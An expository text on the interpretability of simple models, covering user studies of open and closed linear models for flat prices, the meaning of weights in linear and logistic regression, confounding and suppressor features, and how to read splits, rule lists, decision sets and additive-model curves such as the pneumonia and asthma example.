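People more often have to decide whether to trust a model's prediction than calculate it themselves, and knowing how the model works should help. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four preregistered experiments. The 3,800 participants estimated the prices of real flats in New York with the help of a linear model.

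The model used either eight features or only two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. It was either *open*, with its weights on the screen, or *closed*, so that people saw only its predictions. Everyone saw all eight features of each flat. For ordinary flats, the two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same price after rounding to the nearest 100,000 dollars, so any difference in people's behaviour on these flats came from how the researchers presented the model.

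In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised with ten flats. Then, for each new flat, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. People who saw the open two-feature model guessed its predictions best. In a pilot for a later experiment, people with this model made estimates close to its predictions before seeing them, which suggests that they had learned its two weights, 350,000 dollars per bathroom and 1,000 dollars per square foot.

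People who saw all eight weights of the eight-feature model were the worst of the four groups at guessing its predictions, worse even than people who saw no weights. The model is simulatable in Lipton's practical sense, because a person with a calculator needs only eight multiplications and a sum to work out a prediction. Evidently most people didn't do this arithmetic, and when people estimate instead, a long formula can distract them more than it helps.

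Being able to predict the model didn't make people follow it more closely. On ordinary flats, their own estimates were about as far from the model's price with the open two-feature model as with the closed eight-feature one. People with any of the models were more accurate than people without one, but they would have been more accurate still if they had adopted the model's price.

The second experiment, with 750 people, divided all prices by ten to bring them closer to typical American ones and produced the same results. The third, with 1,000 people, used a more direct measure of influence. People gave their own price before they knew about the model, and could revise it afterwards. The measure, called weight of advice, is

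|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's price − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.1 million and moves to $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Again, the open two-feature model had no more influence than the closed eight-feature one. Labeling the closed model's prediction "model" or "human expert" also made no difference.

### Missing an odd flat

An open model could still be valuable if it helped people notice mistakes. To test this, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model valued the second and third bathrooms at a combined $700,000, far more than they could plausibly be worth in such a flat. Everyone who saw the open model could see the weight that caused the mistake.

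In the first two experiments, people with open models corrected this price less than people with closed ones. For a less unusual flat, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved away from the model's price. In the third experiment, open models showed no disadvantage for either flat.

The researchers had two explanations. One is information overload, in which people who look at the weights pay less attention to the flat and overlook its odd combination of rooms. The other is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people's guess of the model's prediction stayed on the screen while they gave their own price. People with closed models often assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so their guesses were too low. People with open models predicted the excessive price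 more accurately, so they saw a high number while giving their own. In the third experiment, everyone saw their own first estimate instead.

The fourth experiment was designed to separate these explanations. Its 800 participants used only the two-feature model and didn't have to guess its predictions, which removed the anchor. Half of them saw a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who saw no warning, people with the open model again corrected the price less than people with the closed one. Both groups made larger corrections when warned, and the difference between them was no longer significant.

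The guesses on the screen therefore can't be the whole explanation. Information overload could explain the result, but two weights are not much information. Alternatively, a visible calculation may make a price look justified, so people question it less. A warning would help against that too. The experiment didn't measure where people looked, so it is unclear whether they missed the odd layout or noticed it and trusted the arithmetic.

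Visible weights can still help people find a model's mistakes. The researchers saw from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they used this to design the odd flat. But they were examining the model for weaknesses, while the participants were trying to price one flat after another. As with Boger and Franconeri's bar graphs, people can overlook something in plain view if nothing directs them to it. The experiments also covered only one linear model, and the participants were ordinary internet users. Estate agents or data scientists might do better.

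### Predicting without knowing the rule

Forward simulation is a convenient test because researchers can count correct answers, but a person may predict a model well and still be wrong about how it works. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would sort wavy curves into two classes and to describe the rule it used. Somewhere in each curve, the researchers had added a peak for one class or a valley for the other, and coloured shading showed where the AI had supposedly found its evidence. The shading didn't reveal whether the feature was a peak or a valley, so people had to work out the rule during 20 practice trials with feedback.

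For some groups, the researchers moved the shading so that it covered only part of the right place. The average score on 20 further trials was 69% when the shading was exactly right, 62% with 85% overlap, 54% with 70% overlap, and 52% with 55% overlap. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was clearly lower when the overlap was 70% or less, but the results don't show whether an overlap of 85% also reduced it.

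Even with perfect shading, the average combined people who had learned to predict the AI with people who were close to guessing. Of the 51 people who saw perfect shading, 23 got at least 80% of the answers right. Only 12 of these 23 mentioned peaks or valleys when they described the rule. Nine described something else, such as a general trend, and two reported no pattern. By contrast, 12 of the 14 people who named the rule correctly also predicted well. Some of the good predictors may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words, since the curves were abstract and unfamiliar. Still, a high score in forward simulation is weaker evidence that a person knows how a model works than a correct description of its rule.

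People's own impressions of their understanding were less reliable than either test. With perfect shading, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With the least accurate shading, 37% still agreed, although that group's average score was barely better than guessing. These ratings were related to accuracy only when the shading was fully correct, and then mainly among people who predicted well. The ratings that Lumadjeng and colleagues collected for their simplified equations therefore show which versions people found easy, but not which they understood.

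## Reading a linear model one weight at a time

In the experiment with New York flats, seeing eight weights at once didn't help people predict the model's output. But each weight has a simple meaning by itself. It is the change in the prediction when its feature rises by one unit and every other feature in the model stays fixed. If a feature rises from x to x + 1, its contribution changes from w × x to w × (x + 1). The other terms stay the same, so the prediction changes by exactly w.

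A reader can understand one weight in a linear model without knowing the others. Suppose a price model has 500 features and gives a weight of 8,000 euros to having a lift. If two flats differ only in whether they have a lift, their predicted prices differ by 8,000 euros, whatever the other 499 weights are. But the reader can't tell from this one weight what price the model predicts for either flat, or which kind of flat would get the highest prediction, because both depend on all 500 weights.

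Naive Bayes also allows this kind of reading. Suppose the word "invoice" appears in 6% of spam messages and 2% of other messages. A naive Bayes spam filter then multiplies the odds of spam by three when a message contains the word. The odds are the probability that a message is spam divided by the probability that it isn't. Even if the filter uses 10,000 words, the factor of three comes only from counts of "invoice", so adding another word doesn't change it. Because naive Bayes computes each word's factor separately, it counts the same information twice when two words always appear together. Linear regression avoids this by fitting all the weights together, but each weight then depends on which other features are in the model.

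### Rooms and area

Suppose a model for one town predicts prices in thousands of euros, with area in square metres:

price = 50 + 5 × area − 10 × rooms

The weight for rooms is −10, although flats with more rooms usually cost more. In this town they are also larger, and on average

area = 20 × rooms + 20

If someone trains a second model on rooms alone, the number of rooms also has to stand in for the missing area:

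price = 50 + 5 × (20 × rooms + 20) − 10 × rooms = 150 + 90 × rooms

Both models predict 420,000 euros for a typical three-room flat of 80 square metres and 510,000 for a typical four-room flat of 100 square metres. For a four-room flat of 80 square metres, the first model predicts 410,000, while the second still predicts 510,000.

The −10 is the difference in predicted price, in thousands of euros, between two flats of the same area when one has an extra room. *Scope of Interpretability* explains that this number can be negative if buyers prefer bigger rooms, because dividing the same area into more rooms makes each one smaller. The 90 is how much more a flat with one more room costs on average when we know nothing else about it. Such a flat typically has 20 more square metres, which add 100,000 euros, and the extra room subtracts 10,000. Both numbers are correct, but the −10 does not mean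 that flats with more rooms are generally cheaper.

### Vaccination and flu

Lipton gave a medical example of the same reversal. The association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model includes features for old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. If vulnerable people are more likely to be vaccinated and the model has no other information about vulnerability, the weight for vaccination combines the vaccine's protection with the higher risk of the people who get it. Lipton used this example to warn against relying too readily on decomposability, the requirement that every part of a model have an intuitive explanation.

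Finnish health records show a similar reversal. *Spotlight influenza* (Baum, Kulathinal and Auranen, 2021) covers about a million people aged 65 and over in each of several winters. In the winter of 2013/14, the rate of hospital visits for acute respiratory infections was 43% higher among vaccinated people than among the unvaccinated. In a regression model of this rate that also included age, sex, vaccination in the previous season, past nights in hospital and chronic illness, the rate was 6% lower among vaccinated people.

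To check whether differences between the two groups could explain the higher rate, Baum and colleagues looked at summer 2013, when the vaccine should have had no effect because hardly any flu was circulating. Vaccinated people still had a 40% higher rate of hospital visits for respiratory infections. Adjusting for the same features reduced the difference to 8%, so most of it came from differences between the people who got vaccinated and those who didn't. For laboratory-confirmed flu, where the vaccine has a stronger effect, vaccinated people had a lower rate even without adjustment.

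Missing features can also make a vaccine look better than it is. Remschmidt, Wichmann and Harder (2015), in *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias*, reviewed 23 studies of flu vaccines. Vaccinated people were in worse health than unvaccinated people in 14 of them and in better health in two, while three showed signs of both. Adding features doesn't always solve this, since in nine studies the vaccine still had an apparent effect outside the flu season after adjustment.

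### When features move together

Holding every other feature fixed can require a comparison that real data rarely provide. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a guide from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, predicts the wages of 534 people from a 1985 survey. Age has a negative weight and work experience a positive one. In all five records that the guide prints, age equals years of education plus years of experience plus six. Someone who follows this pattern can't get a year older while their education and experience stay the same.

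The weights for age and experience make more sense together. The model predicts the base-10 logarithm of the wage, so a weight of −0.031 for age means that each extra year lowers the predicted wage by 7%, and a weight of 0.035 for experience means that each extra year raises it by 8%. When someone spends another year in work, both features rise by one, and the predicted wage rises by about 1%.

Correlated features also make the individual weights unstable. The guide trained the model 25 times on different parts of the data. When the weight for experience was positive, the weight for age was negative, and vice versa. The flats show why this happens. If every flat in the town followed the rule area = 20 × rooms + 20 exactly, these three models would give the same price for every flat:

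- 50 + 5 × area − 10 × rooms
- 60 + 4.5 × area
- 70 + 4 × area + 10 × rooms

No amount of data from such a town could show whether the weight for rooms should be −10, zero or 10. In a real town, the flats that deviate from the rule determine the weight, so if there are few of them, a handful of sales can change its sign.

The weights also depend on the training method. In the scikit-learn example, removing age from the model made the weight for experience much more stable. *Ridge regression*, which penalises large weights, kept both features but gave them small positive weights, and its predictions were about as good as before. *Lasso*, whose penalty pushes some weights to exactly zero, kept one of the two features and dropped the other. According to the guide, a dropped feature may still be related to wages, since lasso drops it only because it adds little to the other features.

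When several features measure nearly the same thing, no single weight represents what they have in common. *Interpreting mutual adjustment for multiple indicators of socioeconomic position* discusses models that include three measures of a person's social position. A reader who takes each weight as the effect of what is unique to that measure implicitly assumes that what the three measures share, which may be the core of social position, has no effect.

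### Units and the size of a weight

A weight's size depends on the unit of its feature. A weight of 5,000 euros per square metre is the same as about 465 euros per square foot, so changing the unit makes the number less than a tenth as large without changing any prediction.

In the wage model, not being a union member has the largest weight, −0.117, which is nearly four times the size of the weight for age. But union membership can only change by one unit, from no to yes, whereas ages in the survey ranged from 18 to 64. The guide therefore multiplies each weight by its feature's standard deviation, which measures how much the feature varies. By this measure, age, experience and education have the most influence. Even this ranking can mislead, because the large effects of age and experience mostly cancel out when both rise together.

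The unit of the prediction also matters and is easy to forget. The model predicts the logarithm of the wage, so the education weight of 0.055 means that each additional year of education multiplies the predicted wage by about 1.13. The guide instead describes it as an increase of 0.055 dollars per hour for each year.

### Irrelevant features and causal readings

A feature can have a large weight even if it has no relation to the outcome. In an example from *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), one feature is the sum of a signal and a disturbance, and another is the disturbance alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. The second feature is unrelated to the signal, but the model uses it to remove the disturbance from the first. Statisticians call such a feature a *suppressor*.

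*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from medicine. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure varies with age. A model may then give age a weight to correct the blood pressure reading for age. Similarly, if a hiring model has a non-zero weight for sex, it may be using sex as evidence about how well people will work, or it may be correcting another feature for the influence of sex. Someone checking the model for discrimination can't tell which from the weight alone.

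Readers are also tempted to treat weights as causal effects. *On the Nuisance of Control Variables in Regression Analysis* (Hünermund and Louw, 2020) examined 724 papers with regression models in two management journals. Of these, 340 interpreted the weights of *control variables*, which researchers include only to better estimate another feature's effect.

To show what can go wrong, Hünermund and Louw simulated 1,000 cases in which a treatment raised the outcome by one unit. One control variable influenced the treatment but had no other effect on the outcome. A second variable, correlated with the first, affected the outcome directly. A model with the treatment and the first control gave the treatment a weight of 0.97, close to its true effect, and the control a weight of 0.54. When they added the second variable, the first control's weight fell to about zero. The treatment's weight in the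 smaller model was therefore a good estimate of its causal effect, but the control's weight was not.

Epidemiologists use the term *Table 2 fallacy* for reading all the weights in a model as comparable effects, because papers often list the weights in their second table. Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo (2026), in *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*, illustrate it with alcohol and smoking. If drinking shortens lives partly by leading people to smoke, the weight for alcohol in a model that includes smoking omits that part of the harm. The weight is correct for comparing people with the same smoking habits, but it understates the total harm from drinking.

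### Log-odds in logistic regression

Logistic regression requires a further step, because its weights add up to the *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = constant + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

Raising a feature by one unit adds its weight w to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^w, where e is about 2.72. The effect on the probability depends on the starting probability, because the curve that converts log-odds into probabilities is S-shaped. With a weight of 1, a one-unit increase that takes the log-odds from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while one that takes the log-odds from 3 to 4 raises it only from 0.953 to 0.982.

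In a logistic model, the same weight can change one person's classification but not another's. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice and Bob, whose risks are 10% and 25%, and a model that labels anyone at 50% or more as high-risk. A feature with a weight of 1.61 rises by one unit for both, which multiplies their odds by five. Alice's risk rises to 35.7%, still below the threshold, and Bob's rises to 62.5%, which makes him high-risk.

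Dervovic and colleagues also tested 36 AI researchers and practitioners at the bank JP Morgan. Participants saw the weights of logistic models with two features, along with an input and its prediction, and were asked how changing one feature would affect the output. They usually got the direction right. When asked about the size of the change, they most often answered "don't know", and most of their other answers were wrong. They did much better with a version that replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 1. There, a weight of 1.61 becomes 0.31, which adds 31 percentage points to any risk until it reaches 100%. This version also turns risks below about 7% into 0 and risks above about 93% into 1, which is a problem if the difference between 97% and 99.99% matters. Nobody had told the participants what kind of models they were looking at, so the study shows that the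 weights are hard to read without instructions, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to convert them into changes in risk.

Adding a feature to a logistic regression can change the other weights, even if the new feature is unrelated to the existing ones. *Making apples from oranges* describes a case in which a randomly assigned treatment multiplies everyone's odds by 10, while a second, unrelated feature makes the outcome nearly certain or nearly impossible for most people. If the model leaves out the second feature, the treatment multiplies the odds by only about 1.6, because it can hardly change the probability for people whose outcome is already almost certain either way. Both numbers are correct. The treatment multiplies the odds by 10 among people with the same value of the second feature, and by about 1.6 when the treated and untreated groups are compared as a whole. In an ordinary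 linear regression, adding an unrelated feature would leave the treatment's weight unchanged, apart from chance variation.

### Whether a weight is an independent part

A weight that changes from 90 to −10 when area is added to the model hardly seems independently interpretable, as Murdoch and colleagues expect the parts of a modular model to be. *Scope of Interpretability* describes the interpretation of each weight as "interlocked" with all the other weights. Haufe and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can interpret even a simple model unambiguously without knowing how its training data arose.

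The reply is that a weight depends on the other features in a known way. They influence it during training, but in the finished model, an extra room lowers the predicted price by 10,000 euros for every flat, whatever its other features. We can also state exactly how the weight would change without area:

weight for rooms alone = weight for rooms + weight for area × extra area per room = −10 + 5 × 20 = 90

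With hundreds of correlated features, this equation has hundreds of terms. A program can still calculate them, but a person can no longer follow how the other features affected the weight.

The reply works for questions about the model, because the weight describes one step in the model's calculation exactly, but not for questions about the housing market. As *Methods Overview* points out, someone who reads a model to learn about the world has to assume that its structure reflects the world. The table shows what a reader needs besides a weight to answer different questions.

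| Question | What the reader needs besides the weight |
|---|---|
| How does a linear model's prediction change if only this feature changes? | The units of the feature and the prediction |
| How does the probability change in a logistic regression? | The starting probability |
| What does the model predict for this flat? | The constant, all the other weights and the flat's features |
| Does this feature influence predictions more than another? | The other weight, how much both features vary and whether they move together |
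| How much more does a typical four-room flat cost than a typical three-room flat? | The weights of the other features and how those features vary with rooms |
| Would training on other flats give a similar weight? | Results from retraining on different samples |
| Would dividing a room in two change the sale price? | Evidence about causes, such as an experiment or well-founded assumptions about what influences what |

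## Reading trees, rule lists and additive curves one part at a time

A weight in a linear model works the same way for every input. A split in a tree or a rule in a list applies only to some inputs, and the rest of the model determines which ones. The curves of an additive model apply to every input, as weights do, but very different sets of curves can sometimes give almost the same predictions.

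### Splits and leaves

A split affects only the cases that reach it. The small tree for flat prices uses distance from the centre only for flats of at least 60 square metres. Someone who reads that split by itself may conclude that distance affects the predicted price of every flat, but it has no effect on the predictions for smaller flats.

Splits near the top apply to more cases, but their effect depends on the splits below them. Take a hallway light with a switch at each end, which is on when exactly one switch is up. A tree can predict it perfectly with three splits:

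- Is switch A up?
  - If yes, is switch B up? If yes, the light is off. If no, it is on.
  - If no, is switch B up? If yes, the light is on. If no, it is off.

If all four combinations are equally common, the light is on half the time whether switch A is up or down, so a reader learns nothing about the light from the first split alone. That split matters only because it determines how switch B affects the light. The question about switch B appears in both branches with opposite results, so a reader who has seen only one branch will be wrong about switch B's effect in the other.

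*Top-down induction of decision trees* (2019) describes how badly greedy training algorithms can fail on this pattern. Suppose the two switches are among n yes/no features. A tree with four leaves is enough, but neither switch is correlated with the light, so an algorithm that chooses splits by correlation may build a tree whose size grows like 2ⁿ before it does any better than guessing. An algorithm that chooses splits by how often flipping a feature changes the answer would find the four-leaf tree, because flipping either switch always changes the light and no other feature affects it.

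To judge a split properly, an algorithm has to consider what the rest of the tree can do with the two groups it creates. Zou, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees*, define the errors of a split this way:

errors of a split = errors of the best subtree on the left + errors of the best subtree on the right

If the tree stopped after switch A, half of its predictions would be wrong. With one more level below that split, the tree makes no errors. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) found in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* that greedy choices reduce accuracy near the top of a tree but hardly matter near the leaves, where few splits follow. Similarly, a split directly above two leaves is easy to interpret once the reader knows which cases reach it, but the meaning of the top split may depend on everything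 below it.

A leaf is easier to read than a split because the leaf and the answers on its path form a complete statement, such as "flats of at least 60 square metres that are three kilometres or more from the centre cost 270,000 euros". Every flat ends up in exactly one leaf, so no other leaf gives a different prediction for the same flats.

The statement may still contain conditions that make no difference. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, examine a tree for tic-tac-toe in which one path has five yes/no questions. Two of the five answers are enough to guarantee the prediction, since all eight combinations of the other three lead to the same result. A reader can't see this from the path alone and has to check the other branches. In the worst case, a path tests every feature in the data when a single one would be enough. A program can find these unnecessary conditions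 quickly, but Marques-Silva and Ignatiev doubt that most people could.

Babbar and colleagues cite a survey in which people found trees with fewer leaves more interpretable and preferred deep trees to shallow ones with the same number of leaves. A deep tree with few leaves resembles a rule list because, for many of its questions, one of the answers leads straight to a prediction.

### Rules in a list

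A rule in a list looks self-contained, but it applies only where all the earlier rules have failed. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, give an example learned from medical records, which begins like this (the body-mass index is on a rescaled range):

1. If the patient has a respiratory illness, smokes and is 50 or older, predict lung cancer.
2. Otherwise, if the patient is at risk of depression, predict depression.
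3. Otherwise, if the patient's body-mass index is at least 0.2 and they are 60 or older, predict diabetes.

The third rule has six conditions when written out in full. Besides meeting its two stated conditions, a patient must fail at least one of the first rule's three conditions and also fail the second rule's single condition. Anyone aged 60 or older is also over 50, so the first rule's age condition can be dropped. The third rule then covers patients aged 60 or older with a body-mass index of at least 0.2 who are not at risk of depression and are not smokers with a respiratory illness. If every rule in a list had two conditions, a reader of the tenth rule would have to consider 20.

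Sometimes even the later rules matter. In one of Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's lists, the third rule has five conditions, but two of them are enough to guarantee its prediction. Whenever one of the other three fails, the second, fourth or fifth rule gives the same prediction. To explain a prediction without irrelevant details, a reader therefore has to check the rules both before and after the one that applied. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also proved that deciding whether any change to a case would alter a list's prediction is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every long list.

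The order of the rules can also help the reader. *Falling Rule Lists* (2014) proposes lists in which the estimated risk never rises from one rule to the next, so a doctor who cares only about high-risk patients can stop after the first few rules. Single rules are also easier to read in such a list. If the third rule gives a risk of 30%, any patient who meets its conditions has an estimated risk of at least 30%, because an earlier rule would have given an equal or higher risk.

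### Rules without an order

Lakkaraju and colleagues designed *decision sets* so that people could read each rule on its own. Each rule applies whenever its conditions hold, with no "otherwise" linking it to earlier rules, and a training program looks for short, accurate rules that overlap as little as possible. On the medical data, the average rule had 3.2 conditions, compared with 8.5 in a rule list of similar length, where the count included the conditions of all preceding rules.

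In one study, 47 students from a data-mining course each saw either a decision set or a rule list. When asked to describe all patients with a given disease, students gave correct descriptions 81% of the time with the set but only 17% with the list. On true-or-false questions about whether certain symptoms were enough for a diagnosis, they scored 97% with the set and 82% with the list. Most students in both groups described their model as a collection of separate conditions, which is correct only for a set.

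The gap in the descriptions partly reflects how much the students had to write. Correct answers averaged 31 words for the set and 121 for the list. The two models also contained different rules, so order wasn't the only difference. Still, the common mistake of forgetting the earlier rules is what one would expect if people read rules as independent parts.

Decision sets have their own problem, because a case may match several rules or none. In one example set, a 65-year-old smoker with a respiratory illness and a body-mass index of 0.3 matches one rule for lung cancer and another for diabetes. The model then uses whichever rule scored better on the training data. Across the datasets in the same study, between 14% and 22% of cases needed this kind of tie-break or a default answer.

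Yang and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Truly Unordered Probabilistic Rule Sets for Multi-class Classification*, point out that ranking the rules to break ties makes them ordered again. Suppose one rule predicts flu if a patient has a fever, and a higher-ranked rule predicts dysentery if there is blood in the stool. A full explanation of a flu prediction then has to mention that there was no blood, although the flu rule doesn't refer to it.

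Their alternative gives each rule a probability calculated from all the training cases that match it, including those that also match other rules. If a new case matches two partly overlapping rules, the model pools the training cases of both. Suppose 80 of the 100 training patients who match one rule had flu, as did 10 of the 50 who match another, and no training patient matches both. A new patient who matches both rules gets a probability of 90/150, or 60%. If all the cases that match one rule also match a broader one, the model treats the narrower rule as an exception and uses it alone. A reader still needs every rule that the patient matches, but can ignore the others.

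Overlapping rules can still be read one at a time if they all predict the same answer. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, consider sets in which every rule is a reason to reject a loan application. If one rule rejects everyone with an income below $5,000, a reader can tell that such an applicant will be rejected without looking at the other rules. To know that an application will succeed, however, the reader has to check every rule. Any tree or rule list with yes/no answers can be rewritten as a set of this kind, but the rewritten rules may be long because each has to state the conditions that were implied by its position in the tree or list.

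### How an additive model gets its curves

*Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) briefly describes the original way to train an additive model, which fits one curve at a time. To predict the prices of flats, the program can start with the average price as the constant. It fits a curve for area to the differences between this constant and the actual prices, then a curve for rooms to the differences that remain. Once every feature has a curve, the program refits each one in turn, starting with area and holding the others fixed, and repeats the cycle until the curves stop changing. Newer programs build the curves gradually from many small trees or train one small neural network per feature.

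The program can then subtract each curve's average over the training data from the curve and add that average to the constant. If the curve for area then has a height of 20,000 euros at 90 square metres, area adds 20,000 euros more to the prediction for a flat of that size than it does on average. A reader can find the effect of increasing the area from 60 to 90 square metres by subtracting the curve's height at 60 from its height at 90.

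### Asthma and pneumonia

A well-known example of reading such curves comes from a 1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network made the most accurate predictions, but a rule-learning program trained on the same data found that patients with a history of asthma were *less* likely to die. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017), the doctors on the project thought the pattern was real. Patients with asthma probably noticed breathing problems early, and hospitals treated them aggressively, often in intensive care. If hospitals had sent these patients home because a model predicted low risk, the patients would have lost the treatment that lowered their risk.

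The team assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, but they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns the network contained, so they used logistic regression instead. That model made the same mistake about asthma, but they could fix it by changing one weight.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. Their additive model had a curve for each feature and a heatmap for each of ten pairs of features. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression and random forests, with an AUC of 0.857 compared with 0.843 and 0.846. The asthma pattern appeared again, as a graph with one height for patients with asthma and another for everyone else. An expert can delete this graph, or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk,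 without changing any other graph.

The other graphs revealed problems that the learned rules had not shown. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, probably for similar reasons. The curve for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and the researchers found that the data contained no patients in this range. Apparently someone had recorded all normal heart rates as zero. A reader who saw only the curve might have concluded that the model had learned something about normal heart rates, so a curve is best read with a chart of the number of cases at each value.

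Seeing the error is easier than knowing what to replace it with. The data can't show how dangerous pneumonia is for asthma patients who don't receive special treatment, because it includes hardly any of them. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which presents a tool for editing additive models, sets the asthma term to average risk and calls this a conservative choice, since the true risk may be higher. It also smooths a sudden rise in the age curve between 81 and 87.

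Deleting asthma from the data before training isn't a reliable solution, because a related feature such as wheezing could take over part of its effect. Caruana recommends keeping the feature and editing the trained model. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) predicts that if the training data also included how patients had been treated, retraining would probably make asthma raise the predicted risk. Whether the original curve is wrong depends on its purpose. An insurer forecasting deaths under current treatment would get better forecasts by leaving it unchanged.

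### Pairs of features

The age curve in the pneumonia model is at −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches 0.35 at 86. These values are log-odds, so moving from 50 to 86 adds 0.62, which multiplies the odds of dying by about 1.9. But the model also has a heatmap that combines age with cancer. In it, risk rises with age for patients without cancer, but among patients with cancer, the youngest have the highest risk. The curve alone therefore doesn't give the full effect of age for any patient.

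A model with ten features has ten curves but 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 possible pairs. If it includes all the pairs, a reader has to combine a feature's curve with nine heatmaps to see that feature's effect. Caruana and colleagues avoided this by including only 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. Their program selected those 10 based on patterns that the single curves had not explained.

Their second model, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had 4,456 terms. The researchers sorted the terms by their contribution to each patient's risk and showed only the top six for three patients. For one patient, all six were drugs, mostly for cancer and its side effects, and together they multiplied the odds of returning by more than four. A reader can check each of these contributions, but the prediction also depends on the thousands of other terms.

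### Kinks in a curve

Some curves are much harder to read than others. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, asked 57 people to rate the mental effort of reading curves from additive models, on a scale from 1 to 9. The people had all passed a short test on line graphs, and the study used 144 curves without labels or context. The best predictor of the average rating was the number of *kinks*, meaning points where the curve changes from rising to falling or back:

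predicted effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + number of kinks)

This formula explained 86.4% of the variance in the average ratings. A curve that only rises has no kinks and a predicted effort of 1.7, which is another advantage of monotonic effects. Going from one kink to two adds 0.56 to the predicted effort, while going from 11 to 12 adds only 0.11. The number of kinks depends on the training method as well as the data. Three types of additive model produced curves with 4, 6 and 50 kinks for the same feature, with predicted efforts of 3.9, 4.4 and 7.1.

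The 86.4% measures how well the formula fits averages, each based on at least 12 people, so it leaves out much of the disagreement between individuals. When people had to choose which of two curves took more effort, the formula matched 75% of their choices. The researchers chose the logarithm after a straight-line formula explained only 73.2%. Another measure, the number of separate rising and falling stretches, did almost as well as the logarithm, at 85.7%. The study gives good evidence that wiggly curves feel harder to read, but little reason to prefer one way of counting the wiggles.

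Perceived effort isn't the same as understanding, though in a preliminary analysis more people misread values from the curves with higher predicted effort. Smoothing a curve makes it easier to read but can remove real detail. In the pneumonia study, smoother curves missed some detail in the age and temperature effects, and the model's accuracy fell to about that of logistic regression.

### When different curves give the same predictions

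An additive model's predictions depend only on the sum of its terms, so Zhang and colleagues warn that the separate terms may not be unique. In the simplest case, raising the curve for area by 10,000 euros everywhere and lowering the curve for rooms by the same amount changes both graphs but no prediction. Centring each curve at zero rules out such constant shifts.

A curve and a heatmap can also contain the same effect. A heatmap for floor and lift can contain the whole effect of the floor, leaving the floor's own curve flat. The usual remedy is to require each heatmap to average to zero along both of its features, which moves everything a single curve can express into that curve. But the averages depend on the data, so the curves do too. Suppose again that a high floor adds 10,000 euros in buildings with a lift and subtracts 10,000 in buildings without one, and that lifts are equally common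 for high and low flats. The floor's curve is flat if half of the buildings have a lift, but rises by 0.8 × 10,000 − 0.2 × 10,000 = 6,000 euros if 80% do. The model makes the same predictions in both cases, so a reader needs the heatmap to interpret the curve.

When features are correlated, their curves can mislead even after centring. In a town where the number of rooms exactly determines a flat's area, and three-room flats measure 80 square metres, a training program could add a bump to the area curve at 80 square metres and an equal dip to the rooms curve at three rooms. The two would cancel for every flat in the town, yet each graph would seem to show something important. Effects can also offset each other in linear models, but only as straight lines rather than as curves of any shape. Statisticians call the problem with curves *concurvity*, and Zhang and colleagues note that more flexible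 curves, such as those from neural networks, make it worse.

In a simulation from their paper, the outcome depended directly on features 1, 5 and 6, and feature 5 was roughly the square of feature 3. A model using features 1, 5 and 6 had a typical error of 0.528, compared with 0.539 for one using features 1, 3 and 6. Random noise accounted for 0.5. The second model is nearly as accurate, but its curves would lead a reader to believe that the outcome depends directly on feature 3. The researchers also tested a training penalty on correlated curves. It made the curves less correlated, but they still depended on each other non-linearly, so each feature's own contribution remained unclear.

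As with weights, the curves still describe the finished model's calculation exactly, even if their bumps don't reflect the housing market.

### How much of the model one part requires

The table compares how much of a trained model a reader must know to interpret one part correctly.

| Part | What the reader can learn from it | What else in the model the reader must know |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in a linear model | Change in the prediction per unit of the feature | Nothing |
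| Curve in a model without pair terms | Change in the prediction between any two values of the feature | Nothing |
| Curve in a model with pair terms | The same change | Every heatmap that includes the feature |
| Leaf of a tree | Prediction for the cases that reach it | The splits on its path |
| Split in a tree | How a feature affects the cases that reach it | The splits above it and everything below it |
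| Tenth rule in a list | Prediction for the cases it applies to | The nine rules before it |
| Rule in a set with one possible answer | Prediction for every case that matches it | Nothing |
| Rule in a set with several possible answers | Prediction for the cases that match it | The rules that overlap with it and the method for resolving conflicts |

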